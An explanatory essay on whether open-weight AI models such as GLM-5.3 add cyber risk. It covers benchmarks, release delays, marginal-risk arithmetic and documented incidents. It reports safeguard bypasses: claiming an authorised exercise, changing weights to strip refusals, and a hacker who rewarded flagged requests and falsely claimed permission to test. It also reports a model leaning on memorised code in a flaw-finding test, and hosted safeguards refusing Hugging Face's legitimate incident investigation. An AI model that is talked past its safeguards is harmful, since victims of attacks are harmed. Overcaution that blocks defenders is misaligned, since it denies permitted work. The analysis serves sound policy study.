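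Others would regulate how models are used. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act, and that governments should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. Even an open model often runs on servers its user doesn't control. The malicious software found in Ukraine in 2025 sent its requests to a hosted copy of Qwen, so the host had a chance to notice them. Laws against fraud and abuse also apply whichever model the culprit used, and they don't restrict honest users.

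However, a rule on use applies only once somebody tries to do harm, and a person running a model at home may never be noticed. That delay may be tolerable for fraud, where the police can investigate and victims can sometimes recover their money. It is much harder to accept for a biological attack, because punishing the attacker would not undo the deaths. Regulating use and harmful adapters therefore makes sense for most of the misuse documented so far, but the possibility of mass casualties is the best reason to also require tests before release.

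## Do the benefits of open weights outweigh the added risk?

The benefits of open weights probably outweigh the added risk for most language models, because someone who wanted to misuse one could usually download another about as good. The balance is worse for image generators, since offenders rely on open weights to make adapters that no reputable service would allow. The hardest cases are language models with new and dangerous abilities. Since August 2026, much of the argument has been about GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks on web browsers.

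### The case for openness

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others argued that open weights let people other than the developer decide how a model should behave, make research easier, and help smaller firms compete. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds privacy and reliability to these benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer can't later change or withdraw the hospital's copy.

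The risk that a model will be withdrawn became obvious in June 2026, when a US export directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. A week later, Lambert and Xu (2026) warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that the directive might be the start of wider regulation restricting or banning open models. They call open source safe, secure and good for economic growth. The comparison with ordinary open-source software is limited, though, because nobody can check a model's weights for flaws by reading them.

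Other supporters are more concerned about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Open weights do stop a few developers from deciding who may use a model, but not everyone who can download a model can run it. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so those who can buy or rent it gain the most independence.

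There is also a security argument for open weights. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more processors, and can check their own software with AI before they release it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so he expects AI to help defenders more. He adds that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years, but these have not transformed their operations. The argument is reasonable for large software companies but applies less well to a small town's water company, which may have no one to run the model or install the fixes.

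### The case for a danger threshold

Seger also led the best-known early case for restriction. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), she and her coauthors accepted that openness had brought great benefits, but argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They proposed getting many of the same benefits through alternatives such as giving researchers controlled access. Her two positions are compatible, since someone can value open models as a check on power and still want developers to withhold models that are too dangerous.

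The main reason for limiting release is that a developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it, but can still publish a harmless one after withholding it for six months. A developer that is unsure which kind it has can keep both options open by waiting. In the meantime, however, people who would have used the model for medicine or defence go without it.

Anthropic followed this reasoning in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. A head start can therefore be useful, though finding a vulnerability is only the first step towards removing it.

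Someone also has to set the threshold. If each company sets its own, a company that sells access to closed models has a financial reason to favor a low one for everyone else.

### The case for release with preparation

A third group expects capable open models to become available whatever any one developer decides, and focuses on reducing the harm they cause. Casper and colleagues' review of open-weight safeguards takes this approach and proposes filtering training data, testing models under tampering and releasing them gradually. AISI likewise thinks that no current method guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

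Others would focus mainly on defences outside the model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to improve security in public bodies and companies before everyone has a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 on their desktop computer. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had given much the same advice in a call to action that week.

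Preparation is useful under almost any policy on open weights, which makes it easy to support. It is harder to say what a developer should do if the defences aren't ready. Someone who believes the models are coming anyway has little reason to ask any developer to wait, and if nobody waits, the defenders get less time. Preparation also works much better for software, where a fix can reach millions of computers, than for biology. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, so it extends responsibility for preparation well beyond the people who publish weights.

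### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It said the model had become so good at this that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to do more safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release.

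Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and calling for an "open shield." It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

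Z.ai described three protections: a system to screen risky requests, a system to monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. The first two don't apply to downloaded copies, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after the two weeks, the company published the 320-billion-weight model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the model for.

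### What the September tests found

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's code engine into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1%, while the best American result was 100%. On a second test, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4% respectively.

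Anthropic's report followed on 29 September and made the gap look much smaller. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a difference small enough to be chance. On a set of 100 harder tasks, in which the model had to take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. GLM-5.2, released only two months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

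The two sets of results are compatible. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted every attempt and gave credit only for complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American result, whereas Anthropic compared it with a model from April, and a model can match the best from April while still being well behind the best from September.

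Anthropic also tried GLM-5.3 on realistic work. One researcher had it examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. At Z.ai's prices, that run would have cost $20.40.

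Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The least successful method was telling the model that the attack was an authorised exercise, and the most successful was changing its weights. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Removing the refusals cost Anthropic about $4,400, and the company estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. That is far more than the few cents or dollars spent in earlier experiments on smaller models, but once one person has paid it, others can use the modified copy. Such copies were online within days of the release.

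An outside security company, Irregular, tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the company's best result so far for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) also describes a separate test in which Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the company examined. Closed models also use remembered code, so the comparison between models may still be fair, but scores on such tests probably exaggerate how well any of them would do on unfamiliar code.

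### Commercial interests

Everyone prominent in the argument over GLM-5.3 has something to gain from it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk observes that Anthropic's stance can be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time". Anthropic ended its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. OpenAI also earns most of its money from closed models. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with advanced hacking skills three days after the announcement.

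Z.ai is a listed company, and its shareholders have gained a great deal from its reputation for strong open models. By late June, after GLM-5.2 drew attention, its shares had risen more than 2,000% from their January listing, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. A warning that a model is almost too powerful to release can also advertise it, though the shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement. Nvidia sells processors, and every firm that runs its own model is a possible customer. Lambert has helped build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and writes a newsletter about them.

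These interests are a reason to weigh measurements that others can repeat more heavily than statements about how worried people should be. GLM-5.3's weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can check most of what Anthropic reported about it, while hardly anyone outside Anthropic can check the figures for Mythos Preview.

### Marginal risk, step by step

A test score doesn't show how much harm a release adds. The marginal risk of a release is

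expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

Kapoor and others proposed six steps for estimating the added risk of open weights. They found that most existing studies of open models had skipped some of these steps, and so couldn't show whether the models added any risk.

One threat is that criminals exploit a browser flaw that the browser's maker has already repaired. Firefox is open-source, so a security fix can appear in its public code before the update reaches users. In the meantime, anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update.

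1. Specify the threat. Here, criminals without expert knowledge of browsers build a web page that steals files from Firefox users who visit it.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Specialists could already work backwards from a fix to a flaw by hand. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes more generally that researchers can find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find without using such models.
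3. List the existing defences. Firefox updates itself on most computers, which limits the time an attacker has.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks worked as soon as a user opened the page.
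5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. The browser's maker could send out updates sooner, or keep a fix out of the public code until the update is ready.
6. State the assumptions. The attacker still has to get people to visit the page, and the estimate depends on how many criminals would spend the $1,000.

The fourth step requires comparing the new model with GLM-5.2, as well as showing that the new model can build the attacks. If GLM-5.2 could have built the same attacks for $1,200, the new model would have added very little. GLM-5.2 failed all 100 of the harder tasks in Anthropic's results, which suggests that it could not have. Epoch's test therefore probably shows an increase in what a criminal can do with an open model.

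The fifth step can change the answer a good deal. Suppose ten criminal groups have the necessary specialists and each harms 1,000 people a year in this way, for a total of 10,000 (all these numbers are invented). If the release of a model raises the number of groups to 50, the total rises to 50,000, so the release adds 40,000 victims. Now suppose the browser's maker halves the interval before updates, so that each group harms only 500 people. With the model public, the total is 25,000. If the maker would have done this anyway, the total without the release would have been 5,000, so the release adds 20,000 victims. If the maker acted only because of the release, the total without it would have been 10,000, so the release adds 15,000.

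So two people who agree on the facts about the model can still reach different estimates because they expect different things of defenders. The calculation also covers only one threat. Someone deciding whether to publish the weights would have to repeat it for the other threats, subtract the attacks that defenders prevent with the same model, and weigh the result against benefits unrelated to security.

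### A baseline that keeps rising

The usual objection to marginal risk is that it can justify a long series of releases that nobody would have accepted all at once. Write R₀ for the harm expected before any of the releases, and suppose that each new model may raise the total by at most 5%. After n releases the total can reach

Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. If each published two models a year and each model raised the total by the full 5%, the total would nearly double in a year (1.05¹⁴ is about 1.98), even though every developer had kept to the rule.

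The arithmetic is correct, but harm doesn't have to grow this way. Defenders also improve between releases, and a new model can't help anyone exploit a flaw that they have already repaired everywhere. Two models with the same skills may add less harm together than the sum of what each would add alone. The objection shows only that a rule based on the latest model doesn't limit total harm, and whether that total is rising still has to be measured.

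OpenAI judged gpt-oss acceptable to release partly because another open model did about as well on most of the company's biology tests. This is good reasoning about a single decision, but the other model's developer could have made the same argument by pointing to an earlier model.

A government could set a fixed baseline by recording what open models can do on 1 January, then compare every model released that year with that record. Twelve small advances would then show up as one large one. The rule would also need a limit on total harm, which is much harder to agree on than a test score. It would be harsh on the developer whose model crossed the limit, because that model might have added almost nothing itself.

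For GLM-5.3, however, the choice of baseline mattered more than any slow accumulation of risk. GLM-5.3 completed four of the 100 harder tasks, a clear jump from the best earlier open model, which completed none. It added almost no new ability compared with Mythos Preview, but hardly any criminals could use Mythos Preview. A marginal risk estimate that treated closed models as available to everyone would therefore have missed most of what changed when Z.ai published the weights.

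### Has anyone traced attacks to open models?

On 6 October, Lambert argued that the predicted disaster had not happened. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarises the post as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert also suggested that if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that a leak would have led to more incidents, but thought it would have accelerated existing trends rather than created a new kind of danger.

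Later that month, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". One was PHP2Shell, named after the programming language behind much of the web, and another affected GitLab, where companies store their code. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier argument but admitted to being "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry maintains software, and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability.

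Lambert also revisited what critics had said in April. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", which Lambert considers more reasonable. As Lambert quotes them, none of these predictions includes an amount of damage or a date, so a bad month for software companies can seem to confirm all of them or none.

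Neither the quiet September nor the bad October is strong evidence about open models. A disclosure is a report of a flaw, and a defender may have found it first. Lambert's best guess is that more people and money have gone into repairing software, and he doesn't connect the disclosures to GLM-5.3. The table lists the main events and what is known about the models involved.

| Event | Model or software involved | Open weights? |
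|---|---|---|
| Attack on Ukrainian officials, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, on a hosted service | Yes |
| One hacker's breaches of at least 14 companies, reported June 2026 (Uren) | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 (Axios) | OpenAI's models | No |
| Automated attack on Taiwan's government, reported August 2026 (Axios) | Open-source AI agents | Unclear |
| Firefox attacks built by Epoch AI (Lee) | GLM-5.3 | Yes, but a test with no victims |
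| Disclosures of October 2026 (Lambert) | No model publicly identified | Unknown |
| Suspected theft of billions from the crypto exchange Binance, October 2026 (Lambert) | No model publicly identified | Unknown |

The Taiwanese case is unclear because an agent, a program that gives a model tools and instructions, can be open-source while the model it uses is closed.

The case of the 14 companies is the best documented, and it involved two closed models. The hacker was a young man in Ethiopia with modest skills, who often gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got round the flags by rewording the requests. Investigators learned all this from files he had left on a hijacked server, including his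 CV.

That case weakens the claim that closed models keep hacking tools away from criminals. It also shows how much attribution can depend on luck. A more careful hacker running GLM-5.3 on rented hardware might have left nothing to trace, so the lack of attributed attacks in September is weak evidence about whether criminals were using the model. The lack of attacks is better evidence against the most extreme predictions, because people would have noticed attacks that crippled hospitals or power grids on a new scale. Lambert's argument is strongest on this point, but a few months of data are not enough to settle it.

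In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a more gradual change that would be hard to see in any single incident. Cybercrime depends on many people doing different jobs, such as selling access to hacked networks or moving the money. Most of it isn't held back by one difficult task, so a private assistant that helps a little with every job could matter more than one that finds brilliant exploits. Saxe still wants American companies to release more open models, because he considers it riskier to leave that market to others.

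### How far behind are open models?

If open models reach dangerous abilities later than closed ones, defenders with access to the closed models have some time to prepare. AISI compared two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, in line with CAISI's assessment in July. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

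The gap was wider in longer attacks. In one simulation, a model had to break into a company network of about 20 computers in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

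AISI describes some weaknesses in the study. Nobody was defending the simulated networks. The researchers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. When they ran the tests, no open model had matched the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

GLM-5.3 has since done so on Anthropic's tests, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. Estimates of its lag still differ, as expected when each organisation combines different tests. CAISI's was about four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. All of these estimates suggest that defenders can count on several months, but not a year.

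Once an open model catches up with closed ones, it is also cheap to run. At advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's longer simulations cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

### What is a delay worth?

The value of a few months' lag between closed and open models depends on how quickly defenders use the time. Suppose that once a fix exists, half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it each month (an invented rate). If the lag is four months and the fix is ready on the first day, about 6% of the computers are still vulnerable when an open model catches up. If finding the flaw and writing the fix takes three of those months, half are still vulnerable. A seven-month lag with the same slow start brings the share back to about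 6%. Three extra months of lag can make a large difference, but so can producing the fix three months sooner.

This assumes that the flaws are old and undiscovered. The Firefox attacks in Epoch's study learned from fixes as they appeared, so a head start of several months doesn't help against them, and only faster updates do. As defenders use AI to find and repair more flaws, they also publish more fixes for attackers to learn from.

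Z.ai's two-week delay was much shorter than the lag, and it isn't clear what it achieved. It doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards, since Anthropic easily got past the safeguards in September. It may have helped the selected partners find and repair flaws in their own software. The best measure of whether the delay worked would be the number of flaws repaired in those two weeks, but nobody outside has published a count.

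A short delay can also benefit the developer commercially. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), the model tester Florian Brand says that developers increasingly keep a new model to themselves for a few weeks before they release the weights. During that time, customers have to buy access from the developer. The developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model announced in October, promised to release the weights by 4 November, which Brand thought would give it about two weeks of exclusive access. Outsiders can't tell from the length of a delay whether it is for safety or for sales. They would need to know what the developer tested and whether any result would have stopped the release.

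### When hosted models refuse to help defenders

The best evidence for Z.ai's "open shield" predates GLM-5.3. When Hugging Face investigated its July 2026 break-in, it turned to GLM-5.2 because safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests. Investigating an attack involves examining malicious code and working out what the intruder did, which safeguards can easily misclassify as planning an attack. Yet the hacker who broke into 14 companies got help by claiming to be a legitimate tester. Uren concludes from this case that a provider can't separate honest security work from crime without knowing more about the user.

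Trusted access schemes are meant to supply that knowledge, and they might have made the open model unnecessary. But they would have to approve likely victims in advance, because a company can't wait days for an identity check during a break-in. An open model needs no approval, and it lets the company keep stolen passwords and customer records on its own machines, which it may be legally required to do.

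Hugging Face didn't need the most capable model available. GLM-5.2 was already about four months behind the closed models when it came out, but it didn't refuse the work and the company could run it, which mattered more. If this is typical, open models somewhat below the most dangerous level could give defenders much of the benefit, and a limit on the most capable ones would hurt them less than Saxe fears. One incident can't establish that, and finding deeply hidden flaws before attackers do probably does take the best models, which most organisations can't get through schemes like Anthropic's.

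### Does one developer's restraint matter?

Uren and Saxe doubt that withholding a model makes a difference, because several other developers will soon publish something similar. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that it can for a while. Withholding the model kept its abilities from most attackers until the end of August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

Withholding a model's weights delays open access to its capabilities until another developer publishes an equally capable model. That delay is roughly the full lag of four to seven months for a developer well ahead of the open models, but it may be much shorter for one in the middle of the field. If Z.ai had kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private, the next open model of similar capability might have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, about two months later. Kimi's high general scores make it plausible that it is as good at hacking, though they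 don't prove it.

A two-month delay is short, but every developer in the middle of the field faces the same calculation, and each can say that its own restraint would achieve little. If all seven of the Chinese developers in *Red Lines* waited, the delay could be long, but any one of them would end it by releasing early, and would probably gain customers. A government that wants the longer delay would therefore have to bind all its developers at once and persuade other governments to do the same. Without such an agreement, a developer can still make good use of its own few weeks or months by giving defenders early access and publishing what they repaired.
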